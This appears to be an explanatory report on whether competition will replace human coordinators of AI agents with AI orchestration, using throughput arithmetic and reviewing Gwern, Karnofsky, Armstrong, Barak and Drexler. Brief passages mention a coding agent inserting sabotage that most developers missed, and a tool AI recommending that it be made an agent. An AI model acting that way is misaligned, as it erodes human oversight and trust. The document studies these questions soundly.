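# Competitive pressure to replace human coordinators with autonomous AI orchestration

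## What a coordinator of AI services does and how the role limits speed

When several AI systems share a large job, the coordinator splits it into parts, assigns them, combines the results and judges them. A person, an AI system, or both together can fill this role. An orchestrator is an AI system or program that fills all or part of it.

Some writers on AI expect competition to push people out of coordinating. A human coordinator adds delay and wages to every job and can oversee only so many agents, so a firm that hands the role to AI should get more work done for less money, and its rivals would then have to do the same. The main counterargument is that speed matters much less for the large decisions about what to aim for and what to accept, so firms have little reason to hand those to AI. Both positions depend on how much of a job's total time the coordinator takes up, which simple arithmetic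 can roughly estimate.

### The five parts of the role

A report on heat-pump subsidies in 20 countries could have one chapter per country. Because no chapter depends on another, 20 AI agents could write them all at once, but the coordinator would still have plenty to do.

The coordinator first sets the goal by deciding who will read the report and what question it should answer. The next step is decomposition, which means splitting the job into smaller tasks and determining which depend on which. The split is obvious here, but someone must still decide that every chapter will use prices from the same year. Dispatch means assigning the tasks to workers, starting them and restarting those that stall. Integration means combining the separate results into one product that works as a whole. If the Polish chapter counts installation grants and the Italian chapter leaves them out, the table comparing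 them will be wrong even if both chapters are correct. Last, the coordinator judges whether the result answers the question and is good enough to send.

Researchers divide the work in other ways. *Human Tool* (2026), a proposal for AI systems that call on people when needed, lists decomposition, role allocation, monitoring and adaptation. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, a mathematical model of the human effort in AI-assisted work, lists specifying, decomposing, verifying and correcting. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, add that whoever delegates a task also hands over authority and responsibility, and that somebody stays accountable for the outcome. If a ministry sets its budget by the heat-pump report and the report is wrong, accountability falls mostly on whoever set the goal and approved the result, and very little on whoever restarted a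 stalled agent.

### Tools, agents, services and open-ended work

A tool AI only returns information or proposals, which a person then acts on. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern, quotes the usual example from the philanthropy analyst Holden Karnofsky, in which Google Maps ranks the routes and the driver decides which one to take. An agent AI chooses and carries out actions over many steps without a person approving each one. The same model can be either. Someone who asks it to outline the Polish chapter, then reads the outline and writes the chapter, is using a tool. The model is an agent if it spends half an hour finding and reading the laws, drafting the chapter and revising it with nobody watching.

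In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler uses a different unit, the AI service, which performs a bounded task on request and can be combined with other services. His model example is translation, where the task ends once the system returns the translated text. Contributors to the discussion forum LessWrong summarize the idea as bounded results from bounded resources in bounded time. A system can be both a service and an agent. The chapter-writing system, for example, acts for half an hour without approval, but it also delivers one chapter and stops. Drexler even allows for services that coordinate other services, so the definition alone does not require the coordinator to be a person.

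The difficulty comes with open-ended work, where nobody can list all the steps or fully define success in advance. Suppose that halfway through the report, seven chapters turn out to describe countries that have scrapped their subsidies and now offer cheap loans. The original brief has no instructions about whether to cover loans. Covering them changes all 20 chapters, and leaving them out may make the report useless to the ministry that ordered it. Somebody has to decide at that point what matters, because the question did not exist before. Liang also observes that in exploratory work generally, people form their intentions while the work is going on, so someone has to be there to react.

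How much work this takes depends on how easily someone can check the result. Tomašev and colleagues put formally verified proofs at one end of a range, because a program can confirm the answer and the delegator doesn't need to trust the worker. Open-ended research is at the other end and requires either a highly trusted worker or intensive oversight. They treat matters of taste separately. A request for "a compelling logo" usually takes several rounds of a person saying what they like.

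None of this quite proves that the coordinator has to be human. Liang's model assumes that the work serves a person's intent, and it leaves out systems that pursue their own goals. Even an AI coordinator without goals of its own might correctly guess what the ministry would have said about loans. Finding out how often it guesses right requires testing.

### One person's minutes

The following timings are invented but plausible, and they exclude the time spent settling the goal. Each chapter takes an agent 30 minutes and needs 8 minutes of attention time, which is the time a human coordinator spends setting up, steering and checking a task. Integration takes the coordinator another 120 minutes.

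Twenty chapters at 8 minutes each take 160 minutes, and integration adds another 120, for a total of 280. An eight-hour day has 480 minutes, so one person can finish at most 1.7 such reports a day. Adding agents or making them faster would not raise this limit, because it depends only on the person's time.

A coordinator can't save time by reviewing only the incorrect outputs. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), an economic model of firms that give their workers AI, explains that workers can't tell which outputs are correct until they review them, so they spend time reviewing every one.

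Suppose instead that an AI coordinator needs 20 minutes in total. Twenty agents write their chapters in parallel in 30 minutes, so the whole report takes about 50 minutes, compared with at least 280 with the human coordinator. This is an improvement in latency, the time one job takes. Throughput, the number of jobs finished per unit of time, can improve even more, because a firm can start a second AI coordinator more easily than it can hire a second editor.

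A firm need not hand over everything at once, and the in-between arrangements matter a good deal.

| What the person still does | Person's minutes per report | Most reports per person per day |
|---|---|---|
| Briefs and checks every chapter, and integrates | 280 | 1.7 |
| Briefs and checks every chapter | 160 | 3 |
| Integrates only | 120 | 4 |
| Reads the finished report for 20 minutes | 20 | 24 |

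In the bottom row, a human still judges the report. Most of the gain in throughput comes from giving up the chapter-by-chapter work and the integration, and a person who does only the final reading gets through 14 times as many reports as one who does all the work. However, 20 minutes may not be enough to judge a report that the person had no part in making.

### How many agents one person can keep busy

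Roboticists studied this problem long before anyone ran language models in parallel. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich examined how many robots one operator could run at once, which they called fan-out. They started from neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps making acceptable progress after its operator turns away. For AI agents, this report uses the more general term "span".

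The derivation is short. The coordinator spends 8 minutes on an agent, which then runs for 30 minutes alone. In those 30 minutes the coordinator can attend to 30/8, or 3.75, other agents. Adding back the agent that had the first 8 minutes gives

span = (run time + attention time) / attention time = 38 / 8 = 4.75 agents.

With five agents, the coordinator already has slightly more work than time, and a tenth agent would mostly sit idle. Olsen and Goodrich describe this as a plateau, where performance rises as the operator gets more robots and then levels off. Olsen and Wood point out in *Fan-out* that a driver can steer only one car because it needs attention nearly all the time it moves, whereas a factory robot may run for months after a day of setup.

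If the agents become twice as fast and write a chapter in 15 minutes, the span falls from 4.75 to 23/8, or about 2.9. The coordinator still clears one chapter every 8 minutes but needs fewer agents to fill the day. Danjou, a chief executive who runs five to twenty agents at once on sales, marketing and personnel work, describes this effect in *The Human Is the New Bottleneck*. Faster agents need a decision sooner, but each decision takes as long as before. (Danjou divides run time by attention time without adding the one, which would give 3.75 instead of 4.75.) Long mechanical tasks need almost none of Danjou's attention. Design and exploration require a choice every couple of minutes, so the span is smallest on the open-ended work where the coordinator's judgement matters most.

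Reported numbers roughly match what the formula would suggest, though the evidence is thin. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at their own research organisation who regularly ran several coding agents side by side. Eight usually had three sessions open, and most of the group worked with two to four. A similar limit, three to five sessions per engineer, led OpenAI to build Symphony, a system for assigning work to coding agents. Danjou manages about half a dozen on a good day.

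### Waiting, switching and trust

The span formula assumes that an agent gets attention the moment it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, studied operators who supervised four simulated drones, and they counted three ways in which a drone ends up waiting. It waits while the operator thinks about its problem. It waits in a queue while the operator deals with another drone. And sometimes it waits because the operator has not noticed that anything is wrong. The thinking time is already inside attention time, and the other two go into the bottom of the fraction:

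span = run time / (attention time + waiting time) + 1.

If each chapter-writing agent waits 4 minutes for the coordinator, the span drops from 4.75 to 3.5. In the drone simulation, accounting for such waits cut predicted capacity by up to 67%, and the largest cause was operators failing to notice that a drone needed them. Even with highly automated drones that needed the operator only for exceptions, the cut was 36%. These percentages may not apply to office work, where a stalled chapter doesn't risk a crash. The paper also cites several studies in which operators did markedly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time, and that finding probably does apply. Seventy percent of an eight-hour day is 336 minutes, which is enough for 1.2 reports instead of 1.7.

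Each time the coordinator switches from Poland to Italy, part of the 8 minutes also goes to remembering what the Italian chapter was about. Olsen and Goodrich suspected that recovering context, more than anything about the robots, sets the upper limit on span, and that it takes longer as the number of robots grows. If so, attention time is not constant, and the formula overstates the span of a coordinator with many agents.

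Trust also limits how long operators leave robots alone. Olsen and Wood found that operators kept redirecting robots that were still making progress, because they saw trouble coming or did not believe the robot would get around it. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, therefore separate how long a robot can run alone from how long its operator thinks it can. In their experiment, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated actual fan-out. A better agent can run alone for longer right away, but operators will not leave it alone for that long until they trust it.

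Better tools help somewhat. Long and colleagues built a planner and dashboard for people running parallel coding agents and tested it with 16 developers, who finished short coding tickets at a 63% higher rate and supervised one more agent at peak. The developers did not report significantly more control over the agents, or more success in redirecting them. Coordinators can also examine less of the agents' work. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats supervision of hundreds of agents as a problem of choosing which ones deserve scrutiny. *OrchVis* (2025), a design for overseeing groups of agents, starts from the finding that a person's effort grows at least in proportion to the number of agents under direct control. It adds an orchestrating agent that summarizes the others' work for the person, which reduces the person's effort by handing over part of the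 coordinator's role.

### Amdahl's law

The general rule behind all these limits comes from computer design. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, was arguing against the hope that engineers could get fast computers by wiring many processors together. About 40% of the instructions in ordinary programs were housekeeping, which seemed to have to run in sequence. Even if engineers halved that share, Amdahl reckoned, it would hold throughput to five to seven times the sequential rate. The paper has no equations. Later writers supplied one, and Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, apply it to teams of AI agents:

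speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / n)

Here p is the share of the work that can run in parallel and n is the number of workers. As n grows, the second term approaches zero and the speedup approaches 1 / (1 − p). If half the work is serial, adding workers can at most double the speed.

With one agent and one person taking turns, the heat-pump report takes 880 minutes, made up of 600 minutes of writing and 280 minutes of the person's attention, so p is 0.68. Twenty agents reduce the total to 310 minutes, which is 2.8 times faster. (A person who checks early chapters while later ones are still running can bring the total closer to 280 minutes.) Even infinitely fast agents would make the work at most 3.1 times faster. If an AI coordinator that takes 20 minutes replaces the person, the serial part falls to about 3% of the work and the maximum speedup is 31 times.

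Liang's model has the same form, with decisions the AI cannot predict in place of the serial share. Under its assumptions, human effort grows in proportion to the size of the task. A 40-country report needs twice as many human minutes on chapters as a 20-country report. Better agents reduce the minutes per chapter, but the total still grows in proportion to the report's size. Liang acknowledges having largely assumed this result and names ways it could fail, including automatic checking and agents that learn during a task.

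Amdahl's formula also ignores the time that workers spend coordinating. Mieczkowski and colleagues gave teams of up to five AI agents 20 programming subtasks, with dependencies that ranged from almost none to a nearly unbroken chain. When the experimenters assigned the subtasks beforehand, the median speedup over a single agent was 1.36. When the agents divided the work themselves, it was 0.88, which is slower than one agent alone. These agents overwrote each other's files and started on functions whose prerequisites did not exist yet, and their median number of failed tests was 19, against 4 for the preassigned teams. So someone or something still has to coordinate the work when no person does, and a team of agents without a coordinator may do worse than a single agent. We can't tell from the experiment whether a human or an AI coordinates better, because the researchers fixed the tasks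 and their dependencies in advance, which isn't possible in open-ended work. Faster teams can also cost more. On the most serial jobs, the preassigned teams used on average nearly six times as many tokens (the units of text by which AI companies charge) as a single agent, for a speedup of 1.13.

The biggest concern with this kind of arithmetic is quality, because the formulas above count every finished job, whether or not it is good. Suppose half of the AI coordinator's reports are unusable. At 50 minutes per report, it still produces nearly five good ones a day, compared with the person's 1.7, provided that someone can quickly tell the good from the bad. If a person needs two hours to check each report, they can check four a day and find two worth sending, which removes almost all of the advantage. Reviewers also miss problems. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with over 100 developers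 in which 94% missed sabotage that a coding agent had inserted into their work.

To assess a real system, whether it plays chess or does AI research, one needs to know which of the five parts of the coordinator's role moved to AI, how much time and money that saved, and how the quality of the work changed. It also matters what people still do, and whether they do it because they are better at it or because nobody has yet tried to automate it.

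## Gwern's 2016 argument that tool AIs become agents

The Singularity Institute was a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of very capable AI. Its staff expected such an AI to pursue a goal, and they wanted to work out in advance how to give it a good one. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) objected that a very capable AI need not pursue a goal and could remain a tool, like Google Maps.

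In Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would maximize some quantity, given the data they have. The only difference is that a tool then explains the result, while an agent acts on it. In most software the calculation and the action are separate pieces of code, so programmers can write the first and leave out the second. An AI coordinator built this way would propose how to split up the heat-pump report and which agent should write each chapter, and no work would start until a person agreed.

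Karnofsky did not expect people to approve everything forever. If a tool's requests to collect more data proved sound, for example, people could stop reviewing some of them. This is a sensible way to save time, but it also gradually turns a tool into an agent. Karnofsky had also heard the objection that teams racing for power would build agents to get ahead. He replied that anyone so reckless would ignore the institute's safety theories too, so the remedy was security that stops people from launching unsafe agents. That may be a good answer to the institute, but it does not reduce the pressure to build agents.

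Karnofsky later became less confident that experts had good reasons not to worry about the goals of AI systems. In *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recalls thinking that the difference between tools and agents might be one such reason.

### A person in the loop sets the pace

Gwern, an independent researcher, answered Karnofsky in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern argues that people who use agents will outcompete people who use tools, because agents act faster and end up more intelligent.

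The economic half of the argument starts from Amdahl's law, under which the slowest step comes to dominate the total time. Gwern says that eliminating a step that takes 10% of the time can raise output by at most 10%, but the correct figure is about 11%. A job that took 100 minutes now takes 90, so ten jobs fit in the time that nine used to take. In general, removing a share s of the time raises output by s / (1 − s). Gwern is right that removing a person who accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions doubles the system's speed.

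The person's share of the total time also grows as the AI improves. Suppose a job takes 50 minutes of an agent's time and 50 of a person's. Removing the person makes the job twice as fast. If a better agent needs only 5 minutes, the job takes 55 minutes with the person and 5 without, so removing the person makes it 11 times as fast. Gwern concludes that replacing people can be worthwhile even if the AI is "inferior in many other respects", as long as it is much cheaper or faster.

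People can also make the result worse. Gwern cites advanced chess, where human players eventually caused their engines to lose games, and airline accidents, most of which now come from human error. The airline example is weak evidence because a count of accidents leaves out the ones that pilots prevented, and Gwern says only that it is unclear whether pilots make flying safer on balance. A stronger argument is that people lose the skill to check a system they rely on, as drivers do with GPS directions. Gwern also expects them to check less as they come to trust it more. The US Air Force had trouble hiring enough people to oversee its drones, and Gwern saw signs that the remaining overseers were starting to approve decisions without scrutiny.

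Gwern accepts that the switch to agents may not happen everywhere, because regulation, unusual situations, fear of rare disasters and the risk that many systems fail at once could all slow or stop it. Gwern predicts that buyers will prefer agents unless they are "considerably worse", but doesn't say how much worse that is.

### Why systems that act may also learn better

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, which gives even firms that care more about quality than speed a reason to adopt them. His reason is that the ability to choose helps at every stage of learning and inference. Neural networks do better when they can use attention, a technique for concentrating on the relevant parts of an input. Some also choose how long to compute before they answer. Training algorithms can pick the examples that teach the network most, and search programs can choose the network's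 design.

A system that chooses its own examples can need far fewer of them. Suppose it has to find the point on a line where the correct label changes from "no" to "yes", to within a thousandth of the line's length. With labelled examples scattered at random, it needs on the order of a thousand. If it can ask about any point, it can ask about the middle, then the middle of the half that contains the change, and so on, finding the point in about ten questions. Real problems are messier, but Gwern cites theoretical results of this kind, in which the number of examples grows with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε, where ε is the remaining error.

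AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, learned first by predicting the moves in human games and then by playing against itself. Gwern credits self-play with raising it from professional to superhuman level, because self-play let it explore positions that no human game contained. Programs trained only on human games can have serious trouble with strategies so bad that no human in the data tried them.

But most of these choices happen inside the computer. A translation program that uses attention only returns a translation, so it is still a tool by Karnofsky's definition. Only learning from actions in the outside world threatens the job of the person who approves those actions. An AI coordinator that dispatches a thousand jobs can see which ways of dividing the work led to chapters that didn't fit together. A tool could learn much of this too if people recorded what happened to its proposals. But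 it would learn more slowly, and it would never see how the rejected proposals would have turned out.

Gwern also offers a "trivial proof" that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can behave exactly like a tool by choosing only to answer questions, so it never does worse than the tool, and it does better where acting helps.

This holds for the best possible agent, because adding options can't make the best option worse. It may not hold for an agent that somebody trains in practice. Gwern acknowledges that the agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting, and that it must plan far enough ahead for its exploration to be worthwhile. The proof also assumes that an agent's errors do no more harm than a tool's. Suppose an AI coordinator makes 100 decisions. Acting without approval saves $10 each time it is right, but it is wrong five times, and each wrong action costs $500. It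 therefore saves $950 and loses $2,500. A tool would make the same five errors in its recommendations, but a person who caught just two of them would prevent $1,000 in losses, more than the $950 saved by skipping approval. An agent that recognised the doubtful cases and asked about them would do better still, but the proof assumes the agent has that skill.

### Barak on specialisation

The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts that people will build useful agents, and he doesn't argue that humans must always stay in the loop. He disagrees with Gwern about where the intelligence comes from. In a system like GPT-3.5, 99.9% of the computing power went into training it to predict the next piece of text. Barak calls the result an "intelligence forklift" and describes the training that turned it into a chatbot as a light adapter. Developers couldn't have trained it mainly through action, because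 training takes trillions of steps and waiting for a real-world response after each one would take too long. In Barak's view, tools and agents specialise, with large predictive models supplying most of the intelligence and a thinner layer on top choosing the actions.

Gwern's and Barak's views are closer than they first appear. In his essay, Gwern calls reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the actions that work, a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. But he recommends it for learning to control things, which is roughly what Barak's adapter does.

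The 99.9% figure is out of date, though. In June 2025, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, by the AI industry research firm SemiAnalysis, still described spending on reinforcement learning as small compared with spending on prediction. But SemiAnalysis' later *RL Environments and RL for Science* credited 18 months of gains in OpenAI's models to training on top of the same base model, GPT-4o. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* also describes a massive shift towards reinforcement learning. The shift had reached suppliers by February 2026, when Kantrowitz (2026) reported in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that Scale AI, which helps DeepMind, Meta and Apple train models, was working mostly on reinforcement learning.

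The base model still learns by prediction, so part of Barak's picture survives. It offers little protection to a human coordinator, however. A forklift needs a driver, but nothing in Barak's argument requires the driver to be a person. (Drexler, too, expects specialised systems to do most of the work, and gives separate reasons for leaving the large decisions to people.)

### Armstrong's tool that recommends itself

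Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* has nearly the same title as Gwern's essay but makes a separate argument. If someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources at hand, those resources include the AI itself, which may be smarter and faster than anything else the person has. For almost any goal, the best plan may therefore be to turn the AI into an agent and give it the goal. This step might not be explicit. The plan could be a complicated one that makes the AI an agent as a side effect, or it could have people consult the AI constantly and always follow its advice.

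Gwern's argument depends on competition because it concerns what buyers and developers choose, while Armstrong's concerns what the tool recommends and so would apply even to a single tool in a world without markets. A reader objected that a tool told to do something finite and then stop would not turn itself into an agent. Armstrong answered that a tool could suggest a plan and stop, as instructed, and the plan could still be to make it an agent. When another reader complained that the scenarios were vague, Armstrong conceded that the argument was clear only in a toy setting and that nobody had yet shown how far it extends to real systems.

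In coordination, Armstrong's scenario can arise without anything sinister. Someone who asks for the cheapest way to produce 20 chapters may get the answer "let the AI assign them", and the answer may be right. A reader of the post asked how anyone would keep people from making a tool more of an agent when each small step "seems like a good idea at the time", and nobody in the discussion had much of an answer.

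### When a buyer would switch

The value of a job determines how much worse an AI coordinator can be before a firm should keep the human. In the earlier example of the 20-chapter report, with invented prices, the human coordinator's 280 minutes cost $280, and the result is good 90% of the time. The AI coordinator costs $30 and succeeds 70% of the time. The agents that write the chapters cost $40 either way, so an attempt costs $320 with the human and $70 with the AI.

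If a good report is worth V dollars and a bad one is worth nothing, the expected profits are

human: 0.9V − 320

AI: 0.7V − 70

The human does better when 0.2V is more than $250, or V is more than $1,250. On a $500 report the firm makes an average of $280 with the AI and $130 with the human. On a $5,000 report it makes $3,430 with the AI and $4,180 with the human. So if the firm gets only one attempt and delay costs nothing, it should use the AI for cheap jobs and keep people for expensive ones.

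A bad report can also cost the firm L dollars in refunds and lost customers, in which case the human is worth keeping when V + L is more than $1,250. A $500 report whose errors would cost $1,000 should therefore go to the human.

Retries change the result. If the firm can detect failures for free and each attempt independently has a 70% chance of success, two attempts both fail only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so the AI succeeds 91% of the time. This costs at most $140, and $91 on average, because the firm needs the second attempt only 30% of the time. Allowing the AI two attempts is cheaper and more reliable than one attempt by the human, so the AI is the better choice whatever the job is worth.

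The human coordinator could try again too, but the AI would still be cheaper. If the firm repeats the job until it succeeds, each success costs an average of $100 with the AI (70 / 0.7) and $356 with the human (320 / 0.9).

This is why checkable output matters so much. If nobody can tell a good report from a bad one, the firm can't choose between two attempts, and its chance of sending a good one stays at 70%. With a reliable check, it can raise that chance by paying for another cheap attempt. If a person spends two hours checking each attempt, at a cost of $120, two AI attempts cost an average of $247, which is still less than $320. The saving would disappear only if checking cost about $176 per attempt, or nearly three hours of someone's time. Checkability also helps during training, since SemiAnalysis found that OpenAI's early gains from reinforcement learning were largest where a program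 could verify the answer.

The weaker assumption is that attempts are independent, because two attempts by the same model with the same brief will often fail for the same reason. Suppose one job in five contains something the AI coordinator always gets wrong, such as what to do about countries that have replaced subsidies with loans. If it succeeds on 87.5% of the other jobs, its overall success rate is again 70%. But two attempts now succeed only 79% of the time, and further attempts can't raise the rate above 80%. The human is worth keeping again once the job is worth more than about $2,040.

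If the firm can detect failures, though, it can try the AI first and call in the human only when the AI fails. That happens on three jobs in ten, so the average cost is $166. Even if the human succeeds on only two thirds of these jobs, the firm gets a good report 90% of the time, at about half the cost of using the human from the start.

| Arrangement | Chance of a good report | Average cost | When the firm should prefer a human from the start |
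|---|---|---|---|
| Human, one attempt | 90% | $320 | – |
| AI, one attempt | 70% | $70 | Job worth over $1,250 |
| AI, two independent attempts, free checks | 91% | $91 | Never |
| AI, two independent attempts, $120 per check | 91% | $247 | Never |
| AI, two attempts, one job in five always fails | 79% | $91 | Job worth over about $2,040 |
| AI first, human takes over failures | 90% | $166 | Never |

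In the last row, people still coordinate the hardest 30% of the jobs. Competition may therefore leave people with only the exceptions before it replaces them entirely. Handling exceptions could be difficult, because someone who sees only the failures gets less practice at ordinary jobs and has to understand each failure from scratch.

### Why the steps in between go too

The calculation so far assumes that the AI takes over the coordinator's whole role. A firm could instead give the AI only the parts it does best and leave the rest to people. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) explain why the firm may give the AI more than those parts.

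In their model, a job is a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or have an AI do it and check the result. The AI can also do several steps in a row, which they call a chain, and the person then checks only the last step's output. If checking takes time t and the AI succeeds with probability q, repeating the step until it succeeds takes t / q of the person's time on average. For a chain, q is the product of the success rates of all its steps, so a longer chain fails more often, but each attempt still needs only one check.

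Their worked example has three steps, with costs in units of a worker's time:

| Step | By hand | Prompting and checking one AI attempt | AI's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Middle | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Last | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each step is assigned separately, the person should do the first two and the AI the last, for a total cost of 35.4. The middle step, for example, costs 6 by hand but 11.7 with the AI (3.5 / 0.3). If the AI does all three, it gets the whole chain right 26% of the time and needs about four attempts, but each attempt costs only 4 to check, so the total is 15.6. In the cheapest arrangement, the AI does the middle step even though it fails at it 70% of the time.

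The same thing could happen to a coordinator's decisions. A human coordinator may judge better than an AI whether the Polish chapter should cover loans. But if an AI does the research before that decision and the writing after it, stopping to ask the coordinator may take longer than throwing away a bad chapter and starting again.

The model makes the same generous assumptions as the retry calculation: the person recognises every failure, each attempt is independent of the last, the AI costs nothing to run, and checking the end of a long chain takes no longer than checking its final step. If checking the whole chain took more than about 9 units instead of 4, the chain would take more units than leaving the first two steps to the person. That seems quite likely in open-ended work, because a reader who sees only the finished chapter may have to redo much of the research to tell whether it is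 right.

The order of the steps also matters. Demirer and colleagues consider an example with four steps, two of which the AI does fairly well. The cheapest arrangement gives the AI both of those steps if they are adjacent, but uses no AI if they are apart. Gains from better AI can also come in jumps. In another of their examples, the AI does only one of two steps as its quality improves from 0.5 to about 0.92 on the model's scale, at which point giving it both becomes cheaper. A human coordinator might therefore keep the same duties through years of AI improvement and then lose several at once.

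Evidence from actual use weakly supports the same conclusion. Demirer and colleagues combined a US government database of occupations with records of what people used Anthropic's Claude for. In the estimates that control for the type of work, a task was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to be given to AI if a neighbouring task was too. Tasks two places away made no clear difference, and the average chain was only 1.45 tasks long. These associations don't show that chaining caused the pattern. The database also doesn't record the order of tasks, so a language model supplied it. A second dataset, in which practitioners had recorded the order, also had longer chains than chance would produce, but they averaged only 1.16 steps. The usage records come from chatbot conversations in 2025 or earlier, so they are limited evidence about agents that now work alone for hours.

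### A tool economy and an agent economy

Gwern's argument implies that an economy would give up a lot by keeping AI as a tool. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND report, estimates how much by comparing a Tool World, where AI only assists people, with an Agent World, where AI can replace them. It simulates both 1,000 times from 2025 to 2045 with different assumptions about the technology.

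In the Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive, and the faster flow of new ideas raises output everywhere. In the Agent World, AI systems also work as researchers and ordinary workers, and their numbers grow as computing power gets cheaper. Each system does the work of 1 to 10 people in production and 1 to 20 in research. The systems are safe and are perfect substitutes for people, and the job losses they cause are not disruptive.

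On average, the Tool World economy grows 2.0% a year and the Agent World economy 5.8%. By 2045 the Agent World's output is 3.55 times as large on average, but a few simulations with explosive growth raise that figure a lot. Steady growth at 5.8% instead of 2.0% would make an economy only about 2.1 times as large after 20 years, and at the Agent World's median rate of 4.6% the ratio would be about 1.65. The Tool World came out ahead in 2% of the simulations, and in all of those the agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

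The assumptions almost guarantee the direction of this result. Human population limits growth in the Tool World by definition, and the Agent World removes that limit, so Sytsma calls the difference unsurprising. The size of the difference is more informative, but it depends on guesses, most importantly about how many agents a given amount of computing power can run. Sytsma's range for that number spans a factor of 1,000.

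Sytsma also finds that most of the extra growth comes only when AI makes up at least 90% of the research workforce. The number of human researchers follows the same path in every simulation, so this isn't evidence that firms gain little until they remove nearly everyone. A 90% share reflects a very large number of AI researchers, whether or not people still direct them.

Sytsma estimates that a cautious government should still prefer the Tool World if its safety and other benefits were worth about 1.2 times a year's GDP. A government that cared very little about risk would need them to be worth 2.8 times. A firm choosing a coordinator for its next report compares its own costs and has little reason to count those benefits, because most of them go to other people.

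Sytsma acknowledges that the model's assumption of perfect substitution ignores the costs of getting agents to work together and may therefore overstate growth. This is the model's largest omission for the question of who should coordinate. Mieczkowski and colleagues' experiment with self-organised teams suggests that coordination costs can be large.

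## Drexler's AI services proposal and the decisions it leaves to people

Drexler allows AI services to coordinate other services, but he expects people to keep making the largest decisions. He was responding to researchers who thought advanced AI would arrive as a single agent that improves itself and pursues its own goals, so most of his report is about safety. In one short chapter, he considers whether competition will force people to give up their decisions, and concludes that it mostly won't for the most important ones.

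### General ability from bounded services

Drexler's alternative, comprehensive AI services (CAIS), is a large collection of systems that each perform a bounded task. No single system needs to do everything, but together they can, because one of the tasks is building new services. If the heat-pump report needs a comparison of Finnish building codes and no service does that, a development service can train one or assemble it from existing parts.

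A collection this large needs a way to find the right service for each task. Drexler suggests representing both tasks and services as long lists of numbers, arranged so that a task lies close to the services that can perform it. Software can then match them without a person assigning each task by hand. Online shops already match customers to products this way, and he cites an algorithm that finds 100 near matches among more than ten million entries within milliseconds. If nothing lies close, the system turns to a slower service that learns the new task from data. If that fails too, AI research services develop a new method.

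### Who breaks down an open-ended task

Someone has to divide a job into tasks before those tasks can be matched to services. Drexler's most detailed account of how to do this is a design for AI-assisted engineering. The client says in ordinary language what they want to build. One service turns the conversation into a rough concept, and another turns the concept into a technical specification, going back to the client to refine the objectives and constraints. Further services generate candidate designs, simulate them, score them against the specification and try again.

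The client therefore helps to settle the goal, and AI does nearly everything else. The main stages of the work are the ones human engineers already use, but Drexler expects AI systems to learn many of the finer divisions themselves. He describes a translation system in which a managing component sends fragments of a sentence to a few of thousands of small networks. These networks all started with the same design but came to specialise in different aspects of language during training. This shows that a machine can learn to divide labour, but the translation system had plenty of existing translations to learn from. Few such examples exist for deciding what a report on heat pumps should cover.

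Drexler also argues that coordination doesn't require one system that knows everything. A chemical company needs chemists, engineers, accountants and people who deal with customers. Managing them requires only a little of what each of them knows, so an AI coordinator could be a specialist too.

In this proposal, AI does most of the decomposition. It is less clear who handles a goal as broad as "cure cancer". In the discussion under Rohin Shah's summary of the report, Peter McCluskey first thought Drexler wanted people to break such a goal into narrower tasks. After rereading, McCluskey concluded that senior people would have a planning service that could handle the broad goal, and would probably restrict access to it. In *Drexler on AI Risk*, McCluskey also mentions that it is hard to model how services would handle the cancer example.

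If a planning service like this exists, removing the person may take little engineering. Wei Dai, another reader, asked why someone couldn't connect the planner to a service that carries out plans, and connect both to the internet. Dai imagined a hurried developer who drops the part that makes plans readable to people and has the planner write for other machines. Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the combined system would still depend on what someone asked it to plan, and that people could add checks between planning and action. That's true, but a developer who wants speed has a reason to leave the checks out.

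### Participation, guidance and monitoring

Drexler distinguishes three ways people can be involved in AI research, based on whether the work has to wait for them. Participation means doing a step of the work, which can hold up every later step. Guidance means setting objectives and assessing results. Monitoring means watching what the systems do, including their use of information and computing power, so that someone can intervene if the systems become dangerous. On the heat-pump report, a person who briefs every chapter is participating. Someone who sets the question and assesses the finished report is guiding, and someone who checks that no agent has emailed a ministry without permission is monitoring.

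People can guide and monitor research from outside its main loop, so a developer can take them out of the loop to gain speed without losing their oversight. Drexler makes this claim only about basic AI research, which produces algorithms, training methods and similar products that don't act directly on the outside world. He expects many applications to need extensive human involvement.

Even in basic research, people guide the work less closely as it speeds up. If they assess the results once a month, they can correct the course about every four cycles when a cycle takes a week, but only about every 720 when it takes an hour. The work continues between assessments, so it can go a long way in the wrong direction before they notice. Monitoring has a stricter time limit, because an intervention has to come before the damage.

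Drexler's main example of an application is biomedical research. He argues that nobody needs to give one system a job as broad as curing cancer, which other writers had worried might lead an AI to steal resources or kidnap test subjects. Different services could develop laboratory techniques, model cells, run experiments and compare proposals, and AI could eventually take over the managerial tasks as well as the technical ones. People would keep strong oversight of investment, experiments on living subjects and the treatment of patients. Law and institutional rules usually require this oversight, so Drexler treats it as part of the task. AI could help by describing each proposal's likely effects on people and pointing reviewers to the parts most likely to concern them.

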